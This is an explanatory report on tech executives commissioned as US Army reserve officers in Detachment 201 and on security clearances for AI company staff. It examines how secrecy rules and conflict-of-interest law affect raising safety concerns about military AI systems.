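# Technology executives as US Army reserve officers, security-cleared staff at AI companies, and what both mean for safety dissent

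## Reserve commissions, security clearances and safety dissent

In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time officers who could keep their civilian careers. Over the following year, AI companies agreed to put their models on classified networks of the US Department of Defense (which the present administration calls the Department of War). Employees need a government security clearance to work on those networks. Both arrangements tie people inside AI companies to the military, the executives by an officer's oath and the employees by a duty of secrecy. Both may therefore affect safety dissent, meaning an objection, raised inside or outside a company, that an AI system or its use is dangerous.

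Suppose a researcher at an AI company supports a model that military analysts use on a secret network, and she notices that when the incoming reports are long, the model leaves some of them out of its summaries without any indication. If this were an ordinary commercial product, she would tell her manager and the company's safety team right away. Here she may not be allowed to, because her manager has no clearance and the head of the safety team is cleared only for a different project. The company's directors have no clearance either, and describing the fault to a journalist could be a crime. She can tell only a few colleagues on the same project and the officials who run it, some of whom would like the system to stay in use.

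The researcher is invented, but her circumstances are real. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Their models will run in two kinds of network, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026): Impact Level 6, for information up to Secret, and Impact Level 7, for highly restricted data. In July, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) wrote to the Pentagon about these contracts and raised the question of what Congress and the public are told about the military's use of the tools. Even if a company learned of the fault the researcher found, it might not be free to fix it at once. Under a memorandum the president signed in June 2026, departments must ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify"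 an AI system that troops depend on, according to the White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

### The Army Reserve, commissions and rank

The Army Reserve is the part of the US Army whose members mostly serve part-time and hold civilian jobs. They usually train one weekend a month and about two weeks a year, but the government can call them to full-time duty, and in an emergency it can do so without their consent. The AI National Security Strategic Reserve, which the White House plans to set up under the June memorandum, is a separate pool of outside experts.

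A commission is the president's formal appointment of a person as an officer. It gives the officer authority over people of lower rank and a duty to obey lawful orders from superiors. New officers swear to support and defend the Constitution and to faithfully discharge the duties of the office. While on duty, reserve officers are subject to military law, which makes it a crime to disobey a lawful order. Civilian employers have no comparable power over their staff. Most officers get their commissions through a military academy, a university training program or officer candidate school, and start at the lowest officer rank. A direct commission lets the Army appoint a civilian for their professional skills, without going through those programs or starting at the lowest rank. The Army has long recruited doctors, lawyers and chaplains this way.

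Rank sets an officer's place in the chain of command. Army officer ranks run from second lieutenant through first lieutenant, captain, major and lieutenant colonel to colonel, with the generals above. A career officer typically needs more than fifteen years to reach lieutenant colonel and may then command a battalion of several hundred soldiers. The four executives started at that rank. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) describes them as lieutenant colonels and part-time "senior advisors" in Detachment 201, the Army Reserve unit also called the Executive Innovation Corps. For an adviser without a battalion, the rank probably matters more for standing with other officers than for power over soldiers.

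A commission does not by itself give an officer access to classified files. Officers go through government vetting like everyone else, and what they may read depends on their duties.

### What the government can classify

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets the basic rules, with three levels of classification based on the harm that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause. Confidential information would cause damage to national security, Secret serious damage, and Top Secret exceptionally grave damage.

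Top Secret is the highest of the three classification levels. People often talk as if there were a level above it, usually meaning compartmented information. This is material, mostly about intelligence sources and methods, that officials divide into separately guarded compartments. A Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to a compartment. An official has to approve the person for each one, and people normally read the material in a specially secured room. A handful of senior officials can also create special access programs, which restrict access in a similar way, including for military projects. Obama told them to create these programs only where the threat to the information is exceptional and the normal vetting for its level is not enough, and to keep the number of people with access "reasonably small."

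A safety finding can easily fall under these rules. Officials may classify information about weapons systems, military operations, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" that bear on national security, and a model that silently drops reports on a military network seems to be a vulnerability in the ordinary sense of the word. Officials may also classify a compilation of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something new that meets the standard. Under Obama's order, a contractor who produces information that she believes needs classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide, and she cannot discuss it freely until then.

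The same order contains limits that favor her:

- Officials may not classify information in order to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare anyone embarrassment. If they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they must leave the information unclassified.
- The government must own or control the information, or someone must have produced it by or for the government. A flaw that a company finds in its own product, with its own test data, will generally fall outside.
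- Anyone with authorized access may challenge a classification, and agencies must make sure that challengers do not suffer retribution.
- Where there is an imminent threat to life, an agency head may authorize disclosure to people who have no clearance.

Most of these limits leave the decision with officials, and the ban on hiding errors depends on motive, which is hard to prove about a document that nobody can be shown. The second limit looks the most useful in practice. If the researcher can reproduce the fault on the commercial version of the model with harmless text, her company can probably study it in the open. She still could not say that the military's copy has the same fault, which is what makes the problem urgent.

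### How a person gets a clearance

A security clearance is a government finding that a person may be trusted with classified information up to a stated level. People cannot apply for one on their own. An agency must establish a need for access before it starts the process, so a company employee depends on having an employer with classified work. To see classified information, a person with a clearance must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know.

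The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes the stages of the clearance process in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). At initiation, the agency collects the applicant's personal history. Investigators then check it, and at adjudication, officials decide whether to trust the applicant. Afterwards, automated checks of government and public records continue, a process called continuous vetting, and can trigger a new investigation if, for example, they turn up criminal activity.

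The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts 95 percent of the government's background investigations, around 2 million a year, according to *Personnel Vetting*, Czyz's (2026) testimony to Congress for the GAO. The CIA, the FBI and the State Department conduct some or all of their own investigations. DCSA also makes 85 percent of federal clearance decisions, according to its own *Personnel Vetting* (2025). Because DCSA is part of the Pentagon, when an AI company has a military contract, the department that buys its model usually also decides which of its employees are eligible to see classified information about how well the model works.

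Many AI researchers cannot get a security clearance. LawAI, a law and AI research institute, looked at how fast the government could bring in outside experts during an AI emergency. It found that the work would often need clearances open only to US citizens, which rules out a significant portion of the AI experts in the country. It also found that the standards on past drug use may disqualify or discourage others, particularly around Silicon Valley. So the colleagues a cleared researcher can talk to about a failure have been selected by criteria that have little to do with who understands it.

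Millions of people are cleared, but the total depends on whether one counts everyone who is eligible or only those with access to classified information. The GAO counted about 5.4 million on October 1, 2022, including people eligible only for sensitive posts. Some 5 million of the total were Pentagon personnel or contractors. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, used newer Pentagon data and found roughly 5.5 million eligible people in early fiscal 2026. Only 2.2 to 2.4 million of them had access to classified information. The rest had passed the vetting but were not in a job that used it.

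Waiting times are harder to establish. For contractor employees, the group that matters here, ClearanceJobs reports DCSA's latest averages as 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one. In both cases the decision took longer than the investigation (126 days against 97 for Top Secret). The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, the senior officials who oversee vetting reform, gives much lower government-wide figures for early 2026. These are about 148 days for the Top Secret tier and 85 for the Secret tier, against targets of 75 and 40, but they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The GAO also found that 86 percent of the timeliness data it analyzed was inaccurate, and says that much of what agencies reported for 2020 to 2024 understated the wait.

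Even on the better numbers, if the researcher's manager applied for a clearance on the day she found the fault, she would have to wait months to explain it to him. Officials can shorten the wait with interim decisions. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 percent of people in vetting can start work before the final decision, but that figure covers every kind of government job, including many that involve no secrets.

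### Facility clearances and need to know

The company needs its own facility clearance before its staff can do classified work. DCSA grants most of these too, and oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). DCSA checks whether a foreign owner or investor could use influence over the company to get classified information or harm a classified contract. If so, the company has to resolve the problem before it can be cleared, often through a formal agreement that limits the foreign owner or investor's role.

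A company with a facility clearance must run a security program and an insider threat program, the second of which is meant to catch employees who might use their access to harm national security, intentionally or not. DCSA inspects sites that hold classified material about every 12 months and most others about every 18 months. If it finds serious failings, it can invalidate the facility clearance, which cuts the company off from new classified contracts, and can revoke the clearance if the company will not or cannot fix them. A company with a large military business therefore has a strong commercial reason to keep cleared staff from talking carelessly, and an employee who is upset about safety may look to a nervous security office much like one who is about to leak.

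The need-to-know rule narrows access further. Cleared staff may see only the classified information their assigned work requires, so two engineers with Top Secret clearances may be unable to discuss their projects with each other. The rule usefully limits what any one spy or careless employee can give away, but it also makes it harder for safety teams to work as they normally do, by collecting failures from many uses of a model and looking for what they have in common. If the same fault appeared in two separate classified projects, quite possibly no one at the company would be able to notice the pattern.

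### How a safety concern ordinarily leaves an AI company

When no secrets are involved, an employee who thinks a model is dangerous can raise the concern at several levels. The employee usually tells their manager first, and most concerns properly end there, with a fix or a good explanation. If the manager is not persuaded, the employee can go to the safety team, which tests models for dangerous behavior and advises on whether to release them. The board of directors is above both and can overrule or dismiss the chief executive.

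Raising a concern outside the company is harder. The United States has no single federal regulator for AI, so an employee has to find an agency with authority over some part of the problem. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, that the company's nondisclosure agreements kept staff from warning regulators. An employee can also talk to the press, or resign and explain why. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team working on how to control future, more capable systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken second place to products.

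Outside routes for raising concerns matter even when nobody uses them, because a manager who knows that a worried engineer could talk to a reporter has an extra reason to take the engineer seriously. Secrecy removes much of that pressure. Employees cannot give classified details to the press, and resignation loses most of its force because the duty of secrecy continues after they leave, so they cannot say what was wrong. Inside the company, the manager, the safety team and the board can each hear the details only if they have the right clearance and a need to know. The remaining routes are mostly official. The law lets cleared employees make a protected disclosure, which employers may not punish if it goes to a listed recipient by a permitted route. Whether that makes up for the loss depends on who those recipients are and how much they understand about AI.

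One of the two questions at issue is how a duty of secrecy affects a person who knows of a danger. The other is how a second allegiance affects a person who decides on safety. For example, the researcher's warning might reach an executive who has the clearances to hear all of it and the power to withdraw the model, but who is also a reserve officer in the army that relies on it.

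## Who was commissioned into Detachment 201 and what they do

Detachment 201 grew out of the Army Transformation Initiative, a restructuring that Army Secretary Dan Driscoll announced in May 2025. Driscoll planned to reorganize the Army's commands, cancel programs that did not fit his idea of a modern force and speed up others, according to Military Times. The new unit was supposed to help by recruiting people who had built commercial technology on a large scale. Its number comes from the code a web server returns when it has created something new, according to a recruit's post cited in Task & Purpose's *Army bringing in big tech executives as lieutenant colonels*.

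### The seven officers

Four people took the oath on June 13, 2025:

- **Shyam Sankar** is chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data analysis software to the military, and was its thirteenth employee. He still held the post on October 11, 2026, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of an interview with him.
- **Andrew Bosworth** is chief technology officer of Meta and reports directly to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He was still there in August 2026, when he told staff to put the time AI saved them into more products, as Stan (2026), in *Meta's CTO told employees to stop asking for more time off*, reported.
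- **Kevin Weil** was chief product officer of OpenAI when he joined. By June 2026 the Army was calling him OpenAI's former product chief. He joined the board of the rocket company Stoke Space in July, according to Mullick (2026), in *OpenAI's Kevin Weil joins Stoke Space board as rocket startup grows*. In August he was seeking a valuation of at least $750 million for a new company working on AI for science, according to Sunil (2026), in *Former OpenAI chief product officer seeks a valuation*.
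- **Bob McGrew** had worked at Palantir and been chief research officer of OpenAI. When he joined the Army he was advising Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company with many former OpenAI staff. He has since co-founded Arda, a startup that aims to bring AI to manufacturing and was raising money at a valuation of $700 million, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Research Chief Aims to Bring AI to Manufacturing*.

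Three more joined on June 10, 2026, and the U.S. Army (2026) gave their posts in its announcement:

- **Dane Knecht** is chief technology officer of Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors.
- **Sam Pullara** is managing director and chief technology officer of Sutter Hill Ventures, a venture capital firm in California.
- **Serkan Piantino** co-founded Facebook AI Research and used to be a vice president of products at Reddit. The Army listed only these past posts for him.

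There appears to have been no third cohort by early December 2026. The bigger change since the unit began is where its members work. In June 2025 they included a serving OpenAI executive, and OpenAI announced a $200 million defense contract within days of the ceremony. Today, as far as their published positions show, none of the seven works for any of the eight companies in the War Department's deals for classified networks. The commissions and the network deals therefore overlap less than they first appear to, and the case of an executive who serves as an officer and can also withdraw a model from the military is, for now, mostly hypothetical.

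Bosworth probably comes closest. Meta develops its own AI models and has partnered with Anduril, a defense technology company, on augmented and virtual reality devices for troops. It is unclear how much say he has over whether Meta releases a particular model. Sankar's position is different because Palantir mainly builds software that uses other companies' models. He might learn that a model had failed on the battlefield before its developer did, and he would also have Palantir's own product to consider.

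Members can change jobs without leaving the Army, as Weil and McGrew have done. The new officers signed up for eight years, and any of them could join an AI developer during that time. Weil may also still own part of OpenAI, which could give him a conflict of interest even without a job there.

### Terms of service

The officers are Individual Mobilization Augmentees, who, unlike most reservists, do not report to a local unit. The three who joined in 2026 must serve at least 112 hours a year, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026). Early reports put the first four officers' commitment at about 120 hours a year. The officers can work remotely, according to Sandboxx's *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit*.

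The executives must serve at least 112 hours a year, or fourteen eight-hour days, which is a little over a third of the roughly 38 days an ordinary reservist serves. Some may serve much more. Defense One's *'Innovation Corps' tech execs are in training, but don't have assignments yet* (July 2025) predicted that they would serve a weekend every month, or 24 days a year.

The pay is trivial for people this wealthy. Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) estimated it at roughly $10,000 a year, depending on the hours. Sankar, who sold about $368 million of Palantir stock in 2024, promised to donate his pay to Army Emergency Relief, a charity for soldiers and their families.

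Reports disagree about how the first four trained. The Army's standard course for directly commissioned officers takes six weeks. Army officials first indicated that the executives would attend it, then said they would get up to two weeks of online and in-person instruction in basics such as marksmanship, rank structure and how to wear the uniform. Task & Purpose corrected its story to say that they would also skip the Army's fitness test. A month later, Defense One described a four-week program and said officers in their category must pass a fitness exam.

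The rules are clearer for the second cohort, whose officers must meet all the requirements of the six-week course, including weapons qualification and annual fitness tests. But they can do part of the course online and the rest at Fort Benning in Georgia.

The executives were commissioned as lieutenant colonels, while most people who receive direct commissions start as captains or majors. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, has defended the higher rank on the ground that these recruits have the education and expertise for it, a basis the law on direct commissions allows. The Army may also have had a procedural reason. According to Military.com, the services can appoint a civilian directly to any rank up to colonel, but a colonel needs Senate confirmation. Lieutenant colonel was therefore the highest rank the Army could give the executives without sending their names to the Senate,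 where members might have asked about their companies' contracts.

How senior a lieutenant colonel is depends on the setting. The rank is senior in a battalion, but at the Pentagon it is often the lowest rank admitted to meetings where generals and senior civilians make decisions. The founding announcement called the four "senior advisors," but when reporters asked about favoritism, Army spokesman Steve Warren said they were not senior leaders, only lieutenant colonels. That answer seems beside the point, because the concern that they could help Meta or Palantir doesn't depend on their rank. A general is likely to listen to Bosworth because of what he has built and whom he works for.

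Candidates need at least ten years' experience and a record of growing organizations, and they should have worked at the level of a company's top executives. The Army says it has cut the time needed to bring in a directly commissioned officer from more than 18 months to about six. At that speed, an executive could become a lieutenant colonel sooner than the average contractor employee gets a first Top Secret clearance.

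### What they have worked on

The Army recruited the first four members before it knew what they would do. In July 2025, an Army official told Defense One that there was no answer yet on which projects they would work on. Each member would work out individually how to spend their working days and who would supervise them.

In its June 2026 announcement, the Army said the first cohort's work over the past year had "influenced" the analysis of data on munitions supply chains, investments in the organic industrial base (the government's own arsenals, depots and ammunition plants), and basic strategies for autonomous systems and drone defense.

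Miller gave the fullest account of the officers' work in a January interview quoted in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). He said the officers had spent time with units, in uniform, to learn what was going on and help the Army decide what to do next. They helped work out how to send software developers to operational units such as the 4th Infantry Division, which tries out new technology for the Army. They also identified critical munitions supply chains where the Army could shorten manufacturing times, and helped apply self-driving car technology to robots in the air and at sea.

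Miller described only one member's individual contribution, Sankar's. The Army bars Sankar from AI programs in his reserve role, so he has advised on managing talent. The restriction keeps him away from Palantir's business, but it also prevents the Army from using him on AI, which is presumably what it wanted him for.

None of this shows how useful the unit has been. The Army has not published the officers' advice, said whether it followed that advice, or reported how many hours each officer worked. When DefenseScoop asked for more details, a spokesperson repeated the list. "Influenced" could describe months of work on a munitions database or a single conversation with a general. Task & Purpose wrote that the executives had helped build tools for analyzing supply chains, which goes further than the Army's wording.

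The lack of detail matters most for the work on autonomous systems. Someone who adapts self-driving technology for a military drone has to decide how reliable the software must be before it can act without a person watching, and how engineers should test it. An executive used to consumer product standards might push for a lower or higher standard than the Army's engineers want. Outsiders cannot tell whether the executives advised on reliability at all or, if they did, what standard they recommended.

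The second cohort had not started on projects when the Army announced it. Howard, the Army's spokesperson, said the three would serve in its cyber field, but that officials were still reviewing their financial disclosure forms as part of a process meant to keep them out of matters that affect their own finances. Stan (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* that ethics watchdogs wanted answers about the new appointments too.

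### Why the Army wanted them in uniform

The Pentagon could already get advice from technology executives without commissioning them, through the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the board for its first years.

DefenseScoop asked Miller roughly this question, and he said in part that the executives wanted to serve. He also said that units respond differently to someone in uniform who comes to work on their problems, and that the executives, unlike civilian advisers, are "deployable assets" who share the risks. Soldiers probably do talk more freely about broken equipment with an officer who spends a week in the field with them than with a visiting board member. But fourteen days a year, some of them remote, leave little time for field visits, and the Army has not said how many visits the executives made.

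A better argument for commissioning the executives is that the Army could call them up in a war. The Army keeps Individual Mobilization Augmentees so that it can expand quickly in an emergency. It cannot call up members of an advisory board, who may be too busy to help. Katherine Kuzminski, who studies military personnel at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Military.com that a war in the Indo-Pacific would require the military to draw on more people like these, and she also suggested logistics experts from UPS and FedEx. If the Army suddenly needed to double drone production, it would help to have people who had already worked with its staff and whom it could call up the same week.

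That argument works better for engineers than for chief technology officers. In an emergency, Bosworth might be more useful to the country at Meta, where he directs many people, than at the Pentagon. The Army, and in a sense Bosworth himself, would have to choose between the two roles.

The Army's founding announcement also said the four would inspire more technology professionals to serve without leaving their careers. The nearly two dozen officials, congressional aides and analysts who spoke to Military.com strongly supported bringing civilian technologists into uniform, but nearly all criticized how the Army had introduced the unit. One congressional adviser was worried because it was not obvious what rich executives stood to gain. One plausible benefit, according to the article, is regular contact with senior Army leaders and more chances to make connections in the Pentagon.

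Advisory boards also have the advantage of public scrutiny, which the Army's case leaves out. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires them to announce their meetings, open them to the public and make their records available, with exceptions for classified matters. In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board voted in public on principles for military AI, including that people should be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. Critics could read the draft and object before the vote, and the Pentagon adopted a version the following year. An officer who gives a general the same advice in a meeting does not have to make it public.

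A uniform makes sense for someone who will spend long periods with soldiers or whom the Army expects to mobilize. For an executive who gives strategic advice two or three weeks a year, it seems to add fairly little beyond access and standing, and the public can no longer see the advice. The case for commissioning executives would look much stronger if the Army showed that its units had changed something important because an executive served with them in uniform.

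### Earlier businessmen in uniform

The best-known businessman to receive a high commission was William Knudsen, the president of General Motors. In 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt asked him to help organize weapons production, and he left the company that year. He worked for the government as a civilian until January 1942, when Roosevelt made him a lieutenant general, four ranks above lieutenant colonel. He spent much of the war sorting out production problems at factories. He had far more authority than anyone in Detachment 201, but he had given up his company post before he became an officer.

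David Sarnoff was an officer in the reserve of the Signal Corps, the Army's communications branch, while he built his career at the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which made radio equipment for the military. He became president of RCA in 1930 and kept that job when he went on full-time duty in Europe in 1944. There he worked on communications for General Eisenhower's headquarters, and he came home a brigadier general.

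The Army has had a reserve officer at the head of one of its suppliers before. Military.com is probably right that issuing uniforms to such people is largely unprecedented in the modern era, but only if that era starts after the Second World War. Unlike in Sarnoff's time, the Army now has a unit built around the arrangement, recruits for it, and gives executives the rank at the start. Sarnoff's wartime service was also full-time and took him away from running RCA, while members of Detachment 201 can serve part-time and keep working at their companies.

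The scientists who designed the atomic bomb are a more instructive case. In 1942 the Army planned to commission them as officers at the new Los Alamos laboratory. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the laboratory, was willing. But Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, two physicists he wanted to recruit, objected that military rank would interfere with scientific work, where junior people have to be free to tell senior ones that a calculation is wrong. The Army agreed to start the laboratory under civilian management and commission the scientists later, when the work became more dangerous, but it never commissioned them. Bacher took the job on the condition that his acceptance letter would count as his resignation on the day the laboratory became military.

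Rabi and Bacher were worried about a laboratory where everyone would hold a military rank. Detachment 201 is different, because Bosworth's commission gives him no military authority over his engineers at Meta. The worry would apply more directly to a company where many of the technical staff were officers and some outranked the colleagues they disagreed with.

### Recruiting below the executive level

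The armed forces are now also recruiting technology workers below executive level. The Army has begun to offer direct commissions to people with three to five years in technology jobs, who would enter as lieutenants or captains and serve in operational units or on command staffs. Most recruits under this expansion will enter at these ranks, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army hopes to lure civilian tech workers*, and the fields include AI, cyber and space. In June 2026 the Navy advertised for its own reserve innovation unit. It sought early startup employees and people who had built successful products, and said it would consider their published research and open-source contributions.

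A good part of the technical staff at an AI company meets those requirements. An engineer who tests models during the week could soon be a reserve captain in a unit that uses them. The engineer would have much less power than an executive over a model's release, but would be much more likely to notice something wrong with it.

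## Conflicts of interest and the limits of recusal

A reserve officer's civilian employer may want the Army's business. A conflict of interest exists when a person's official work could affect their own finances or their employer's. An officer who advises on his employer's contract has a conflict even if the advice is honest. The usual remedy is recusal, which means staying out of the matter.

### What the criminal law covers

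The main rule is section 208 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, which Congress passed in 1962. Under it, people commit a crime if they participate "personally and substantially" as government officers in a "particular matter" in which they know that they, or certain people and organizations tied to them, have a financial interest. The Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016) adds that the matter must have a "direct and predictable effect" on that interest. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the violation is willful.

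Suppose the Army asks Meta's Andrew Bosworth whether soldiers should keep testing a headset that Meta is developing with Anduril. He could break the law without signing anything, because participation includes recommendations and "the rendering of advice." Under the regulations, his advice could count as substantial participation even if the general who asked for it did the opposite, though simply hearing about the tests would not.

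The headset tests are also a particular matter, because they concern a specific product and the companies that make it. The term covers contracts, claims and applications, as well as policy that focuses on a discrete and identifiable class of people or companies, but not broad policy that affects a large and diverse group. Under the government's ethics regulations, for example, safety standards for trucks on interstate highways are a particular matter, but a change in how taxpayers calculate depreciation is not.

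An effect is direct if there is a close causal link between the decision and the money, and predictable if there is a real, not speculative, possibility that it will occur. The amount of money is irrelevant. If the Army is likely to order headsets that test well, the effect of Bosworth's advice is probably both direct and predictable.

As long as Bosworth works for Meta, Section 208 counts Meta's financial interests as his, even if he sells his Meta shares. The section also counts the interests of an officer's spouse, minor children and general partners, of any other organization where the officer is a director, trustee, officer, general partner or employee, and of anyone with whom the officer is negotiating about a job.

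The list produces some odd results for the other members. Kevin Weil has to count the rocket company Stoke Space because he sits on its board. If he has sold any stake he had in OpenAI, he no longer has to count OpenAI under section 208, though under a separate ethics rule officials should generally stay out of matters involving an employer they left within the past year. Bob McGrew was an adviser to Thinking Machines Lab when he joined the Army. The list doesn't include advisers, so unless he was legally an employee or held a stake in the company, its interests may not have counted.

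An officer with a conflict can still take part in a matter if the official responsible for the appointment grants a waiver in advance. The official must decide in writing, after full disclosure, that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the officer's integrity. The test is looser for members of federal advisory committees, who can get a waiver if the government's need for them outweighs the potential conflict. An executive on the Defense Innovation Board could therefore get a waiver that the same executive could not get as a reserve officer. Agencies must release both types of waiver on request, except for material they can withhold under freedom of information law. The Army does not seem to have said whether any member of Detachment 201 has a waiver.

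### How the law classes reserve officers

Most federal conflict-of-interest laws apply less strictly to "special Government employees," people who work for the government for no more than 130 days in any 365. Under 18 U.S.C. § 202, a reserve officer is a special Government employee while on active duty solely for training. A reserve officer who volunteers for more than 130 days of extended active duty counts as an ordinary officer under these laws, but one whom the Army calls up involuntarily remains a special Government employee. A federal appeals court enforced the 130-day threshold against a reserve officer in 1994, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *U.S. v. Baird, 29 F.3d 647 (D.C. Cir. 1994)* (1994).

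Detachment 201's members, who must serve at least 112 hours a year, are well below that threshold. Section 208 applies in full to special Government employees, but some other conflict-of-interest rules are looser for them. Federal law normally forbids a company to pay an official for government work, but special Government employees are exempt, so Meta may pay Bosworth for his days in uniform. The law also normally bars officials from representing a private company before the government. For special Government employees who have served 60 days or fewer in the past year, that ban covers only matters that involve specific parties and that they worked on as officials. These laws alone would not stop Bosworth from advising a general about drones and trying to sell the Army a Meta product the next day.

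The definition in section 202 also omits "inactive duty," the short blocks of work without active-duty orders that make up much of reservists' service. Another federal statute provides that reservists who are not on active duty do not become federal employees because of their reserve status. A defense lawyer could argue that section 208 therefore does not cover advice an executive gives from home on an inactive-duty day. The argument might well fail, because the general definition of a special Government employee is broad. The Pentagon's ethics regulation also covers reservists when they perform official duties, so the Army could discipline the officer in any case. But whether the conduct was a crime could depend on which kind of duty the officer was on that day, and the Army has not said how members' hours divide between the two.

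### Whether the Army changed its rule

In June 2025, Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* reported that the four executives would not recuse themselves from "business dealings" with the Pentagon, and that there was "virtually no systemic oversight" of the potential conflict. The article did not attribute the first claim to a named official. When reporters asked what oversight there was, Army spokesman Steve Warren replied that the executives made no acquisition decisions, and that favoritism would defeat the Army's purpose because the Army wanted competition. His quoted remarks did not mention recusal or financial disclosure.

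A year later the Army sounded much stricter. Its spokesperson, Lt. Col. Orlandon Howard, told DefenseScoop that recusal was "mandatory" in any matter affecting members' financial interests. The safeguards he listed were a confidential financial disclosure form, annual ethics training and "a legal review of each work task." He also said the law barred members from taking part in choosing vendors.

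Most of these safeguards were not new. Section 208 already applied to the executives when they took the oath, and the Army could not have excused them from it without a waiver. *Tech execs join the Army. Critics say it's an ethical minefield* (Mayes-Osterman, USA TODAY, July 2025) reported that the four, like other reservists, had to declare potential conflicts. Military lawyers reviewed the forms and could order an officer to sell investments. Palantir's Shyam Sankar said on July 7 that lawyers decided what he could work on and that his assignment had little to do with technology or AI. Warren had said that the executives would help the Army think about its use of AI, so the lawyers seem to have had some effect within weeks.

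So the legal rule stayed the same, and the main change was in how the Army described it. The Army may also have tightened its practice, since there is no mention of annual training or a review of every task in the accounts from 2025. The Army could have avoided much of the criticism by explaining the rule at the start.

The two accounts may be compatible. Members must recuse themselves from individual matters as officers, but they can keep doing business with the Pentagon as executives. On that reading, Military.com's headline remains accurate.

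### The complaint to the inspector general

The Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general on July 1, 2025, to investigate the appointments. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the group argued that the four had a continuing financial interest in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. It warned that they might engage in self-dealing or use nonpublic government information to benefit their employers. It noted that Palantir and its subsidiaries alone had won more than $1 billion in Pentagon contracts.

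The complaint made a strong case for motive but cited no conduct, because the Army had not yet decided what most of the executives would do. A financial interest in "the adoption of Artificial Intelligence" is also not enough for a violation, because the officer must take part in a particular matter that affects that interest.

The inspector general does not appear to have published any response to the complaint. Platte Moring took over the post on December 22, 2025, after the complaint was filed, according to the inspector general's office (DoD OIG). In June 2026, The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* still described the complaint only as a request for an investigation. Inspectors general do not announce every inquiry they open or decline, so the lack of a published response is not evidence for or against the executives. An investigator would now have more evidence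 to examine, including a year of assignments and the legal reviews that the Army says it carried out for each one.

### Where recusal stops working

Sankar's case is the easiest for the Army to defend. He holds Palantir stock and options worth more than $200 million, according to The Next Web, and Palantir has an $823 million Army contract for intelligence analytics. The bar on AI work keeps him well away from that contract. Talent is a much safer subject, because advice on how the Army should promote technical officers is broad personnel policy and any effect on Palantir would be speculative.

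Personnel policy can still affect what the Army buys. If Sankar persuaded the Army to recruit many more engineers from companies like his, some of them would probably prefer the software they already knew. He told USA TODAY that he recruited the other three members of the first cohort, so his views on who should join seem to have some influence. None of this would violate section 208, because too many other people's decisions come between his advice and a sale. The restriction also covers only the subjects he works on, so he can still get to know the officers who will use Palantir's products.

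Broad strategy is harder. Imagine that an executive whose company sells AI models gives a general one of these pieces of advice:

- The Army should renew its contract with the executive's company.
- A planned contract for battlefield planning software should require a feature that only a few companies offer, including the executive's.
- Every brigade should use AI for planning within two years.

The first is plainly illegal without a waiver. The second almost certainly is too, because a contract is a particular matter even before it is awarded. The third could well be legal, even though it might be worth far more to the company than either of the others. The executive's lawyer would argue that it is broad policy about how the Army fights, and that no company gains until Congress funds it, officials write requirements and someone wins a competition.

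Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) raised this gap in a letter to Michael Obadal, a senior director at Anduril whom the president had nominated as under secretary of the Army. Obadal planned to keep Anduril stock units worth between $250,000 and $500,000 and to recuse himself where necessary. Warren wrote that recusal would not be enough, partly because he might breach it by accident and partly because some Army work would affect Anduril without fitting the "narrow definition" of a particular matter. Obadal's case was more serious in that an under secretary has far more power than a part-time lieutenant colonel. But he would have left his job at Anduril, while Bosworth and Sankar still work for companies that sell to the military.

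The gap is narrower than it might appear from the letter. If only a handful of companies can supply what a strategy calls for, the strategy resembles the truck standards, which count as a particular matter because they focus on one identifiable industry. A cautious Army lawyer could require recusal on that ground. The same reasoning applies to safety advice. Suppose the Army asks a member how reliable software must be before a drone can act without a person watching. If the member's company sells such software, it could benefit from a low standard that lets its product in or a high one that shuts out a rival. The member would probably have to recuse, and the Army would then lose the view of someone who knows how such systems fail.

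Legal review depends on an accurate description of the task. According to The Next Web, the Army says that members have taken part in "collaborative advisory and brainstorming sessions" on subjects including autonomous systems. A lawyer can approve a session on drone defense in advance, but good brainstorming leads to subjects nobody planned to discuss. If a general asks halfway through which kind of model works best, the executive has to recognize the conflict and stop talking, in front of people who want an answer.

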